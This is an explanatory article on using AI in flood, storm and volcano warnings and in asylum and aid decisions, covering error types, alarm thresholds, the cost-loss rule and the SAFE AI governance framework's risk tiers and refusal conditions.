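# Using AI in disaster warnings and refugee protection, where one wrong decision can kill

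## What these systems decide and how they can be wrong

Disaster agencies, asylum authorities and aid organisations have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions on which lives depend. Machine-learning models forecast floods and storms. Language models draft warnings and summarise asylum interviews, and aid organisations are beginning to add AI to the scoring tools that rank households for aid. These systems are all decision support, which means software whose output informs or shapes a decision that a person or institution answers for. Two invented cases show how it can fail.

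One evening, a forecasting model estimates a 34% chance that a small river will flood a town before morning. The system signals only when the estimated probability reaches the town's alarm threshold, which is 40%. It therefore sends no signal, nobody wakes the duty officer, and at four in the morning water enters the lower streets.

A woman spends three hours telling an asylum officer, through an interpreter, why she fled. Near the end she mentions that a militia commander has twice come to her sister's house asking where she is. Software reduces the transcript to a page and a half that covers her journey, her schooling and her brother's arrest but omits the commander's visits. The caseworker reads the summary, finds no threat aimed at her personally, and refuses the claim.

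Both are misses: the danger was real and the system stayed silent about it. In most other respects the cases differ.

### Warning a town, judging a claim

A flood warning goes out quickly to everyone in an area. The Irish Times' *'The most valuable thing we can give people is time'* (2026) describes a system for Dublin that should give up to 21 hours' notice of severe weather, which is a long time for a city flood. An asylum claim usually takes far longer to decide, so there is time to check the transcript again if someone has a reason to.

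In both settings, some errors are harder to reverse than others. A family that spends a night in a school gym because of a false alarm can go home in the morning, but a missed warning cannot be corrected after the flood. A tribunal can overturn a wrong refusal of protection until the person is removed. After that, the error may have led to refoulement, the return of a person to a place where they face persecution or other serious harm.

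The largest difference between disaster warnings and asylum decisions is probably who notices a mistake. When a flood warning fails, the whole town knows by morning, and the river gauge has recorded the peak, so anyone can count the failure later. Asylum decisions have no comparable record. If a summary of a woman's asylum claim leaves out the commander she mentioned, she may never learn that the summary existed, and the file looks normal to the caseworker. If the state sends her back, it has no step in the process for finding out what happened to her. This is one reason why statistics on warnings are much more extensive than those on decisions about individuals, and why most of the numbers below come from weather.

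### From data to action

Both kinds of decision follow the same steps. Someone collects data, a model or a person makes a prediction from the data, someone decides, a message goes out, and people act on it. An interview summary takes the place of the prediction, though it isn't strictly one, because it turns raw material into what the decision-maker reads.

The United Nations' Early Warnings for All initiative aims to cover everyone on earth with disaster warnings by 2027. Its *Terms of Reference and Strategic Plan* divides the warning chain into four "pillars", each led by a different body. The UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR) leads on knowledge of risk, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) on observation and forecasting, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on getting warnings out, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparedness and response. No pillar is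 devoted to the decision to warn, which is the step that failed in the invented town.

AI use is most advanced in prediction. According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, AI-based and hybrid systems increasingly support daily and medium-range forecasts at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and at the German, Canadian and US weather services, while many tools for forecasting the next few hours are still being tested. During Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, US forecasters examined an experimental Google system alongside their conventional models. The system produces up to 50 scenarios for a storm, and ITU's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* reports that a large portion of them showed Melissa reaching Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. WMO also warns that AI models may do worse where observations are sparse and when events are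 rare.

AI is used at the other links too. ITU reports that a model in Tonga counted buildings and coconut trees in imagery so that planners could simulate flooding and redraw evacuation plans. China's MAZU system generates reports on disaster conditions. Chatbots now relay official warnings to people who ask, with mixed results. Mail & Guardian's *When the waters rise, can AI deliver reliable flood warnings?* (2026) describes a test in which most of 36 chatbot answers to questions from six African countries gave sensible first advice, but some systems could not determine whether a warning was current or which place it covered. The person who ran the test wrote the article, and 36 answers is a small sample.

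In refugee work, AI tools are used mostly on case files. Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, an opinion piece by the researcher Mona Hedaya, mentions British pilot projects that summarise asylum interviews. It also mentions an AI strategy from the UN refugee agency that lists interview transcription and the determination of refugee status among the uses. Aid agencies in Jordan have for years compared households by income, debt, health, housing and caring duties. That framework is not AI, as Hedaya says, but AI tools are now being added to frameworks of this kind. She worries that hardship which fits the categories is easier to rank while the rest drops from view, which can happen with or without AI.

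An error made early in the chain carries through to later steps, because each step relies mainly on what the previous one passes on. If a summary omits a threat, the caseworker cannot weigh it. A correct prediction can also fail to help people because of a problem at a later step. ITU and its partners mapped mobile coverage against flood-prone areas in Liberia and found people at risk whom no phone alert could reach. A forecaster would count a flood there as a success if the warning went out in time, even though people without a signal would not have received it.

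### Counting the errors

A system that either signals or stays silent has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented detector that watches 100 rivers for 1,000 days each. A flood occurs on 1 in 1,000 of the days examined, a frequency called the base rate. The detector signals on 95% of flood days and on 1% of days without a flood.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
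| **System signals** | Hit: 95 | False alarm: 999 | 1,094 |
| **System stays silent** | Miss: 5 | Correct negative: 98,901 | 98,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the detector's 1,094 alarms (about 9%) are real. Quiet days outnumber flood days by 999 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of quiet days can outnumber the real alarms. The share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the base rate of floods, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of quiet days that set off an alarm. If floods came on 1 day in 10, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real. At 1 day in 1,000, its makers would have to cut *f* tenfold, to just under 0.1%, to make half of its alarms real.

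The false alarm *ratio* and the false alarm *rate* are easily confused. The ratio is the share of issued alarms that no event follows, here 999 out of 1,094, or 91%. The rate, as EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* defines it, is the share of non-events on which an alarm went off, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. A vendor who advertises 1% and a critic who complains of 91% may be describing the same product. Specialists mix the terms too, and *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US tornado warnings, calls the ratio the "false alarm rate".

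In a made-up example from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, a forecaster wrongly predicts rain on 15% of dry days, fifteen times the flood detector's rate. But only 32% of the rain forecasts are false, because the base rate is high, with rain on 105 days of the year.

Overall accuracy is close to useless for rare events. The flood detector is right on 99.0% of days, but one that never signals would be right on 99.9%. In 1884 a forecaster named Finley reported that his tornado predictions were 96.6% accurate. His peers pointed out, as DTC's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* recounts, that always predicting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

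Alarms that are mostly false are often still worth having. An alarm from the invented detector raises the chance of a flood from 0.1% to almost 9%, which is enough to justify sending someone to look at the river, though perhaps not evacuating a town. The US National Weather Service also accepts that most of its tornado warnings may be false. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, give its official tornado targets as a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and a detection rate of at least 72%. Over twelve years the service met the false-alarm target nine times and consistently fell short on detection. *False alarms and close calls* disputes the conventional wisdom that people stop listening after too many false alarms. CAWCR accepts deliberate over-forecasting of a rare event when a miss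 has serious consequences.

### What the threshold does

Lowering the alarm threshold turns some misses into hits and some quiet days into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. If the river town had set its threshold at 30%, the siren would have sounded that night, and on many other nights. An agency chooses its threshold by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms. Two systems can therefore make different errors even if they distinguish dangerous days from safe ones about equally well.

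*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models missed 70% to 82% of the heat records over land, while the physics model missed 47%. But 65% of the heat records that the physics model forecast did not occur, compared with 29% to 50% for the AI models. When the researchers separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, they found that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes. Most of the gap came from calibration. Developers typically train AI weather models to keep the average error small, which pulls forecasts towards the middle, so they seldom reach record levels. If that is right, an agency could catch some of the missed records without waiting for a better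 model by issuing warnings at less extreme forecast values, though it would also issue more false alarms. The test covers only one year and four models.

AIFL, ECMWF's AI model for river flow, raises few false alarms but misses most large floods. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, tested it on about 2,000 river basins. For floods expected about once every five years, 14% of its alarms were false, and it caught 14% of the floods. For floods expected once every ten years or less often, it caught none and had a false alarm ratio of zero. The model cannot have raised any alarms at that level, because with no hits, a single false alarm would have made the ratio 100%.

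The scoring was strict, since a flood forecast one day early counted as both a miss and a false alarm. When the researchers applied the same gauge-based flood level to both the forecast and the river, AIFL caught a quarter of the ten-year floods, and 71% of its alarms at that level were false. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), a blog post about the model, claims "zero false alarms" across all flood sizes up to the 50-year flood. The paper's figures contradict that claim for the more common floods, and a buyer who read only the post would not learn that the zero means little for the rare ones.

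The same table works for decisions about people, but the name of an error depends on what the system looks for. If a tool looks for need, a miss leaves out a person who qualifies, which aid workers call an exclusion error. A false alarm causes that error when the tool looks for fraud instead. If the invented detector checked 100,000 aid applications, of which 100 were fraudulent, it would flag 999 honest applicants. A low error figure for such a tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as the event.

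### How much the system does by itself

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels of automation, starting with a person doing everything by hand, but three degrees are enough for this section.

At the lowest degree of automation, the system advises and a person decides. The British asylum pilots work this way: the software summarises the interview and, according to Undark, a caseworker makes the final decision. At a higher degree, the system acts unless someone stops it. For example, a siren might sound ten minutes after the signal unless the duty officer cancels it. Anticipatory action, which is aid released before a disaster when a forecast crosses an agreed trigger, can work the same way. At the highest degree, the system acts alone. A chatbot that tells a parent whether to leave the house does this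 if no official checks its answer, even when the warning it relays came from a human forecaster. One service can therefore have different degrees of automation at different steps.

UNDRR's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems* calls for human oversight of life-safety decisions, and WMO holds human experts responsible for evaluating what AI produces. An advisory system meets that demand only when it raises an alarm. The river town's duty officer had full authority to warn but slept through the night, because the advisory system there brought a person in only when it signalled. On the nights when it stayed silent, it was in effect acting alone. Similarly, nothing prompted the caseworker to look for the sentence that the summary left out. Reviewing the outputs would have caught neither error. Someone would have had to look at the 34% that evening although no alarm had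 gone off, or open the transcript although the summary looked complete.

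## Deciding whether to use AI at all

Before an organisation discusses thresholds or review procedures, it has to decide whether the tool does better than the best available alternative for the people it will affect. That alternative might be a forecaster, a caseworker with the full transcript, a volunteer with a phone, or nothing. The flood model failed the river town when it issued no warning at 34%, but whether the town would be safer without the model depends on what it would have instead.

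### Better than what?

Suppose a tool catches 80 of every 100 floods. In a valley where nobody issues warnings, using it means 80 more floods are caught. In a valley where forecasters already catch 90, replacing them with the tool means 10 fewer are caught. If the agency instead keeps its forecasters and uses the tool as a second source, and the tool catches half of the 10 floods they miss, the total rises to 95.

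The figure of 80 isn't enough to work out that gain of 5, because a tool that catches 80 floods in 100 could catch all of the floods the forecasters miss or none. If forecasters catch a share *h* of floods and the tool catches a share *c* of the ones they miss, together they catch *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*. If the tool's misses were unrelated to the forecasters' misses, *c* would be 0.8 and the gain would be 8 floods. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because the tool and the forecasters often rely on the same gauges and do badly on the same storms. A buyer should ask how the tool did on the floods that the agency's own forecasters missed. There will be few of those, so the answer will be a rough estimate.

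A second source also adds false alarms. If it detects 5 more floods but raises 150 more false alarms, the agency gets 30 false alarms for each extra flood detected. A forecaster can check the tool's alarms before anyone acts on them, but will probably dismiss some real ones.

The forecasters may also work differently once they have the tool. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework for aid organisations, lists over-reliance on a forecasting model, with a loss of analytical capacity, among the long-term risks. If the forecasters themselves caught 80 instead of 90, and the tool still found half of the 20 they missed, the total would be 90 again and the agency would have gained nothing.

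Even in the valley without warnings, it may be wrong to compare the tool with having nothing, because the same money could buy something else. If volunteers upstream with a painted post and a phone would catch 60 floods for the same price, the tool's advantage over them is 20 floods. McElhinney and colleagues think that many humanitarian problems do not require AI and that a simpler solution is often the right one. They want an organisation to describe its problem in plain language before anyone mentions AI, and the project is not ready if the organisation cannot do this.

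For asylum interviews, the same comparison is between a caseworker who reads a summary and one who reads the full transcript. The numbers are harder to get here. If caseworkers noticed 95 of 100 decisive statements when they read transcripts and 85 when they read summaries, using summaries would lose 10. The hours saved would make up for that only if the authority used them for something that recovered more than the summaries lost. Delay also does harm, but an applicant allowed to stay in the country until the decision does not face refoulement while she waits.

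It is much easier to find estimates of how much time AI saves than of how many facts it loses. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, reports 25,000 refugee-status interviews a year, lasting three hours on average, and expects automated transcription to save up to 25,000 hours, or up to an hour per interview (*AI Approach*, 2025). It also expects more accurate records, since interviewers now struggle to transcribe by hand. That may well be right, but it needs to be tested against the interviewers' own records, especially in languages with little training data, such as Sorani Kurdish, for which the agency is building a model in Iraq.

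### The SAFE AI risk tiers

The SAFE AI Framework gives aid organisations a procedure for deciding whether to start or continue using an AI system. How much of the procedure applies depends on the system's risk tier. CDAC Network (an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises), The Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory published the framework in May 2026 with British government funding.

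| Tier | What it covers | Typical time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Baseline** | Advisory, easily reversible, mainly internal uses that do not directly influence decisions about people | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and a brief record of the system |
| **2: Enhanced** | Uses that shape priorities, targeting or operations while people keep oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment and record, technical checks, some co-design with affected communities |
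| **3: High-risk** | Uses that directly affect access to aid, protection or information, face the public or run automatically at scale, with a high cost of error | Varies, ongoing | Everything in Tier 2, full co-design, continued monitoring and probably outside specialists |

The risk tier depends on how a technology is used, so the same technology can fall into different tiers. Translating a report for a colleague is generally low-risk, but live translation during medical triage is not, because an error can kill. McElhinney and colleagues name early disaster warning and landmine clearance as processes where a wrong output can have devastating consequences.

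When an organisation is unsure which tier applies, it should choose the higher one. The asylum summary could fit Tier 2 because a caseworker makes the final decision. But the summary also determines what the caseworker knows about the claim, and a mistake can lead to the applicant losing her protection. These risks suggest Tier 3, so the summary should go there. The framework is written for aid organisations rather than governments, but an asylum authority could apply the same reasoning.

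The requirements grow with the risk of the system, not the size of the organisation. A local group with three staff that wants to run a flood-warning chatbot would have to meet every Tier 3 requirement. This is defensible because the people who rely on the chatbot face the same danger whoever runs it. But some small groups will give up on useful tools because they lack the resources for the procedure.

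### Gates and grounds for refusal

An organisation has to pass three decision gates before launch. At the first, it decides whether the problem is real, the data are adequate and AI is the right tool. At the second, after the design work, it reviews the risks, the safeguards and what affected communities contributed. At the third, after testing, it compares the results with the performance it agreed on and names an accountable owner, who has authority to pause, change or withdraw the system. The organisation can still stop the project at this third gate, even if it approved the project at the first two. A fourth gate applies for as long as the system runs, with outcomes ranging from no change to permanent withdrawal.

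The team that builds a system should not also approve it. An organisation that decides against AI should record why, what it will do instead, and what would have to change for it to reconsider. Recording the alternative is particularly useful because it makes the organisation consider the people who will go without the tool.

McElhinney and colleagues also set out six conditions for refusal. If any of them holds and the organisation cannot mitigate it, the organisation should pause, redesign or stop:

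- Affected people have no clear, accessible way to question a result or seek a remedy.
- Nobody clearly answers for the decisions that the system influences, or has authority to stop it.
- The system reuses data in ways that people would not expect today, without new safeguards that involve them.
- The system would significantly affect people who cannot refuse it, leave it or meaningfully consent, for example because they depend on aid.
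- Automation would replace essential human judgement and reduce discretion, personal contact or understanding of the context.
- The main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or a donor's expectations, and not evidence of better outcomes for affected people.

Read literally, the condition about people who cannot refuse covers almost every system in this field. A family that needs food cannot decline to be ranked, and nobody can opt out of a siren. The result therefore depends on whether the organisation can mitigate the problem, which the organisation judges for itself. The condition about cost and donors is closest to the comparison with the best alternative, because it requires evidence of improvement. None of the six conditions refers to how often the tool is wrong.

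A separate rule governs what staff may do with an output. If an error would do little harm and the use is internal, they may act on outputs with light review, such as spot checks. If an error could do more harm than that, every output is only a recommendation for a human expert to evaluate. The rule doesn't cover a public chatbot that gives a clinic's opening hours, because its errors do little harm but it is not internal.

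This rule would have helped the river town only if the 34% estimate counted as an output that an expert had to see. A valley without a weather service may have no expert to evaluate the outputs. The rule is therefore hardest to satisfy where the tool would warn of 80 more floods, unless a forecaster elsewhere agrees to do the evaluation.

The framework is voluntary and gives no certification. It also covers supplier contracts and people's right to know that AI is in use, but an organisation that ignores those parts breaks no rule unless a law or donor separately requires them. Organisations approve and monitor their own systems, and the independent audit function that should eventually check them does not yet exist. CDAC Network's *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* explains that assurance is credible only if the assessors are separate from those they assess. McElhinney and colleagues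 accept this and describe their framework as a foundation for assurance, not assurance itself. These details come from Version 1.1. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* (2026) lists a Version 1.2, from August, that supersedes it, so anyone applying the framework should check the current wording.

### Where the numbers are missing

In its *AI Approach*, UNHCR commits to assessing the risks and impacts of its own AI systems at the planning stage, checking for bias, keeping people in command and designing tools with refugees. A review board examines whether the systems meet the agency's standards for security, compatibility and scale, and staff record AI risks in a register. One planned tool will look for bottlenecks in refugee-status procedures, such as a shortage of interpreters for some languages. UNHCR says it does not aim to automate decisions on who qualifies for refugee status. Starting with bottlenecks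 is sensible, because misidentifying one wastes time but does not itself deny anyone protection.

The document contains no risk tiers and no conditions under which UNHCR would refuse a tool. It requires an impact assessment but lists no findings that would stop a project. Two managers could therefore follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

The early-warning report by UNDRR, WMO, ITU and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation covers a wider field in less detail. Its published recommendations, which ITU summarises, call for:

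- ground stations, satellites and sensors good enough to support AI;
- national focal points, clear accountability and human oversight of life-safety decisions;
- tools that work in several languages and with poor connections, designed with the communities that will use them;
- systems that can exchange data along the whole warning chain;
- lasting funding to take pilots into regular operation;
- a focus on existing gaps.

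The focus on existing gaps fits the worked example, because it means using AI in the valley without warnings before the one with good forecasters. But the recommendations do not define what counts as a life-safety decision. If only the order to evacuate counts, a model that never alerts the duty officer would get no oversight.

None of these texts sets a numerical limit on errors. The SAFE AI Framework comes closest, because it requires organisations to identify target values when they buy a system and to record, before final approval, the values that count as acceptable performance. Organisations choose these values themselves, and no independent auditor currently checks whether they are strict.

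The same limit would not suit every agency. A rule that no flood tool may miss more than 10% of floods would ban the tool that catches 80 in 100 from a valley where people now get no warning. It would also allow an agency to replace forecasters who miss 5% with a tool that misses 9%. It makes more sense to set each limit by comparison with the warnings people would get without the tool. For the second valley, the agency could write that the tool may be used as a second source if it finds at least 4 in 10 of the floods forecasters missed in the past and adds no more than 20 false alarms a year. Those figures are invented, and a real agency would have to defend its own. The US weather service's published targets for tornado warnings show that this is possible, and a reviewer could later check whether the tool had met the agency's figures.

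### The argument over refusal

One reason to refuse an AI tool is that the people it harms often cannot consent to its use, detect its error or contest the result. A patient can usually decline a drug, and will often notice if it makes her ill. The woman whose summary omitted the militia commander could not decline the summary or notice the omission, because she did not know that the summary existed. The fact that AI tools make mistakes is a weaker reason to refuse them, because people make mistakes too.

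This weakens the evidence for the tool as well as her position. If applicants cannot report errors, the authority's error count stays low and the tool looks safe. But arguing that the tool does more good than harm requires a reliable error rate. McElhinney and colleagues warn that a lack of reported incidents does not show that a system is safe. They describe outputs that drop people from lists while nobody checks, because everything appears to be working. A faulty tool can exclude people at several agencies at once, whereas a careless caseworker affects only their own cases.

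Asking communities for consent doesn't always solve the problem. In Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, the framework's researchers found that organisations had sometimes consulted people and then ignored what they said.

Human decisions can fail in the same ways. A tired caseworker may overlook a mention of the commander in a full transcript, and the applicant won't find out about that either. So these points count against AI only where it makes errors more common, harder to notice or harder to reverse than they already are.

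Deciding not to use AI can also lead to deaths, because some people may then get no warning at all. They did not consent to this, they will probably never learn that an agency rejected a tool that might have reached them, and they have no decision to appeal. According to the United Nations' *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025*, 119 countries, or 60% of the total, reported having a warning system that covers several hazards. Among small island developing states, the share was 43%. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) counts 128 countries with at least some capacity, and slides from an ITU workshop estimate that about a third of the world's people lack adequate systems. Aid agencies have lost money and staff since 2024, so the alternative to AI is getting worse in some places.

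These figures show how many people need warnings, but not that AI can provide them. ITU lists limited infrastructure and data among the reasons why many communities remain unprotected. Such gaps make a new source of forecasts more valuable, but also leave less data for building or checking one. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* summarises an expert report for the European Commission, which found AI promising for frequent, data-rich hazards such as floods and weak where situations are new or suitable data are missing. The ITU slides propose a pilot in which weather services with few resources would compare AI models with physical ones. The results would be more useful for deciding whether to use AI than further estimates of need.

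A poor tool could also be worse for people than no tool if it made them trust later warnings less. But research on US tornado warnings gives some reason to doubt that false alarms alone have this effect.

An organisation can find out most of the facts that should settle the matter:

| What to find out | Favours using the tool | Favours refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| What people have without it | No warning, or help that comes too late | A working service that the tool would replace |
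| How it performs on local cases | It finds cases that the alternative misses | Nobody has tested it there, or it misses the same cases |
| Whether errors come to light | A gauge or a follow-up visit reveals them | Nobody learns what happened afterwards |
| Whether anyone can correct an error in time | A second check or an appeal comes before the harm | The harm comes first, or is permanent |
| What happens to existing checks | They stay in place | The tool removes them |

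In the valley without warnings, most of these facts are reasons to use the tool, as long as it has forecast past floods on that river or similar ones and its alarms reach people. A flood that the tool misses is still a disaster, but nobody would have forecast it without the tool either, and everyone will know about it the next day.

The asylum summary is nearly the opposite case. Caseworkers can make a better-informed decision by reading the transcript, and a summary's omissions may never be discovered. Critics have called on Britain to suspend its asylum tools, and an authority in this position should not let summaries replace transcripts until it has shown that caseworkers find as many decisive facts with summaries as with transcripts. If the same software pointed out passages that a caseworker might have overlooked after reading the whole transcript, it would be a second source and much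 easier to justify, as long as caseworkers kept reading the transcripts.

The decision is hardest where there is neither a warning service nor the records needed to test an AI tool. People there may badly need the tool, but nobody can say how well it will work. An agency could begin by sending someone to check the river after each alarm, without evacuating anyone based on the alarm alone. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary trip. If the observer also recorded floods that came without an alarm, the agency would have the start of a local record after the first rainy season.

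## Setting the point at which the system raises an alarm

The cost-loss rule gives the probability at which an action, such as checking the river or evacuating a town, becomes worth taking. That probability is the alarm threshold for a system that triggers the action.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not a flood comes, and prevents a loss *L* if it does. If the agency does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the probability of a flood. Acting costs less on average when *C* < *pL*, or *p* > *C*/*L*, so the alarm threshold should be *C*/*L*. Only the loss that the action would prevent counts towards *L*, since the agency suffers the rest of the damage either way.

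If flood barriers cost €20,000 to put up and would prevent €500,000 of damage, the threshold is a 4% chance of flooding. Putting them up on 25 evenings with that chance costs €500,000 and prevents one flood's damage on average, so the agency breaks even. On an evening with a 10% chance, it gains €30,000 on average. When the chance is 4%, 24 of every 25 alarms will be false, so an agency that follows the rule can't treat a high false alarm ratio as a fault in itself.

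The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from an agency's threshold how it weighs misses against false alarms. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss loses *L* − *C* more than a hit would have, so an agency with a threshold *t* is treating a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. For the barriers this is 24 times. For the river town, with its threshold of 40%, it is only 1.5 times, which is hard to defend when people are asleep on the ground floor. The town made this judgement by choosing 40%, even if it never discussed how bad a miss would be.

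The same arithmetic shows which users a given system can help. The hypothetical detector that watched 100 rivers had 95 hits, 999 false alarms and 5 misses in 100,000 days. The table compares three users, with *C* set to 1. Without forecasts, each user would always act or never act, whichever costs less. With perfect forecasts, each would act only on the 100 flood days. The detector's value is the amount it saves compared with having no forecasts, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save.

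| User's *C*/*L* | Cost without forecasts | Cost with the detector | Cost with perfect forecasts | Value of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,144 | 100 | −16% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 1,344 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 6,094 | 100 | 94% |

The first user would do better to ignore the detector. It helps anyone whose *C*/*L* is between 0.005%, the chance of a flood when the detector is silent, and 8.7%, the chance when it signals. Users with a higher *C*/*L* shouldn't act even when there is an alarm, and those with a lower one should act every day. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), a paper on forecasting disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, reports that the range of users who benefit from the basic model narrows as the disturbances become more extreme.

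A fixed cut-off can hide the fact that users with different *C*/*L* ratios need different alarm points. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (2026) applies the same measure of value to maps of tsunami flooding, but first marks a place as flooded only if its estimated probability of flooding is at least 50%. That cut-off suits a user whose *C*/*L* is one half. Someone deciding whether to walk uphill has a far lower ratio and would want a map of every place with at least, say, a 1% chance of flooding. If the underlying probabilities are good, the 50% map is much less useful to that person than a map the model could produce with a lower cut-off.

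### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that floods follow about 10% of the forecasts that give a 10% chance. If floods actually follow 6% of the forecasts that give a 2% chance, an agency with a 4% threshold won't raise the alarm when it should. Many machine-learning models don't produce a probability at all. A forecaster for the New Zealand volcano Whakaari produces a score between 0 and 1. In records from 2011 to 2019, a score of 0.85 came up 203 times, and an eruption followed in 11 of those cases, or about 5%. Reading 0.85 as an 85% chance would have overstated the risk by a factor of about 16. Agencies can correct for this by checking how often the event followed each score in the past, but that is difficult when the event is rare.

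To apply the rule, the agency also needs to know the costs. If it overestimates *L* by a factor of two, its threshold will be half what it should be. This changes the decision only when the forecast probability falls between the wrong threshold and the right one. An agency that uses 2% where 4% would be right still acts correctly at 1% and at 10%. A more serious problem arises if the cost of one alarm depends on how many came before, as it would if people stopped responding.

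A third assumption is that one decision-maker bears both the costs and the losses. A hospital that needs six hours to move its patients has a different *C*/*L* from a family with a car, so a single siren can't suit both. One option is to publish the probability and let each user apply their own threshold. That works for a port or an electricity company, but is less useful to a family deciding what to do at four in the morning.

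Finally, the rule doesn't allow for waiting. Waiting may be better than acting on the current 5% probability if a better forecast is due in an hour and the town would still have time to leave. But if the road out floods first, waiting has the same result as deciding to stay. Human review also uses up some of the time people have to leave.

### Weighing lives against lives

Evacuations can kill people too, through road accidents or the strain of moving someone who is seriously ill. Suppose an evacuation is expected to cause 0.2 deaths and would prevent 80 if the flood came. Evacuating then prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, when the probability of a flood is above 0.2/80, or 0.25%. At a probability of 1%, it prevents 0.8 deaths on average and causes 0.2. At 0.1%, it prevents only 0.08 and still causes 0.2.

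The effect of people staying behind depends on where the 0.2 deaths come from. If they all happen among residents on the road, and half the residents stay at home, the evacuation causes 0.1 deaths and prevents 40. The threshold remains 0.25%. But if the deaths happen among the crews who drive out at night to run the evacuation, the 0.2 stays the same however many residents leave:

| Share of residents who leave | Deaths prevented if the flood comes | Threshold if the deaths are among residents | Threshold if the deaths are among crews |
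|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 40 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 20 | 0.25% | 1% |

The table assumes that the people who stay face a typical level of danger. If they are mainly those in the most danger, for example because they can't walk, the evacuation prevents fewer deaths than the table shows, and the threshold rises in both columns. The agency would do better to send transport for those people than to warn less often, because transport raises the number saved.

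No town would evacuate at every 0.25% reading, because it would have to do so about 400 times for each flood. The calculation leaves out lost wages, closed shops and the misery of sleeping on a gym floor. To include them, an authority has to compare money with lives. If an evacuation costs €10 million, and the authority is willing to spend €5 million to prevent one death in road safety, the €10 million counts as 2 more deaths. The threshold rises to 2.2/80, or 2.75%. An authority that declines to evacuate at 0.25% has already given some weight to losses other than deaths, even though some people will object to pricing lives at all.

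False alarms might also make people less willing to leave next time, and even a small effect would matter. If each false alarm cut the share of residents who leave in the next real flood by one percentage point, it would lead to 0.8 more deaths, four times as many as the evacuation itself causes. The lives-only threshold would then rise from 0.25% to about 1.2%.

### The eruption forecaster

Whakaari, an island volcano off New Zealand, erupted on 9 December 2019 while 47 tourists and guides were on it, and 22 of them died. A week earlier, a panel of experts had put the chance of an eruption over the following four weeks at 8% to 14%, according to *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions*. If the danger was the same every day, the chance in any 48 hours was about 0.6% to 1.1%. Using the shorter window barely changes the decision to close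 the island or keep it open, because closing it for two days also costs about a fourteenth as much as closing it for four weeks. To improve that decision, a forecast would have to identify which days are more dangerous.

A machine-learning forecaster described in *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) may be able to do this. It uses patterns in ground vibrations that recur before eruptions at different volcanoes. Its developers used 73 years of seismic records from 24 volcanoes, covering 41 eruptions, so that the method could also work at volcanoes with few recorded eruptions.

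In a 2026 study, which they describe in Hindustan Times' *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*, members of the team asked how many false alarms are acceptable in return for such a forecaster's warnings. They re-analysed its performance at five volcanoes in New Zealand, Japan, Chile and Russia, where it estimated the probability of an eruption within a rolling 48-hour window. At Whakaari, on data not used in training, it anticipated four of five eruptions, but warnings were also in force with no eruption for about 15 days a year, or 4% of the year. Using a cost-loss model, the researchers estimate that acting on the warnings could reduce preventable losses by 30% to 90%.

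These figures are encouraging but rough. Four detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, a conference abstract by Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026), bases the 30% to 90% range on replays of the Whakaari eruption and Japan's 2014 Ontake eruption, and on hypothetical high-impact scenarios. The range therefore reflects assumptions about costs as well as the forecaster's skill. The researchers say their modelling is not a full cost-benefit analysis of volcano monitoring.

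From February 2020 to August 2021, an earlier version running live at Whakaari raised three alarms, but no eruption came. Earthquakes elsewhere in the region had set off all three, so the developers added a filter to remove such signals. Replaying old records can't show how a model will cope with disturbances nobody has anticipated.

Ardid and colleagues conclude that a forecast is most valuable when it minimises missed eruptions, and that the best thresholds fall within a stable range across volcanoes and cost assumptions. The stable range would be very useful if it holds up, because an agency would need only approximate costs to set its threshold. But minimising missed eruptions makes a forecast more valuable only up to a point. One version of the forecaster missed an eruption in 2016, and catching it would have required a threshold so low that warnings covered about half of all days. Warnings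 that frequent might be no more useful than closing the island permanently.

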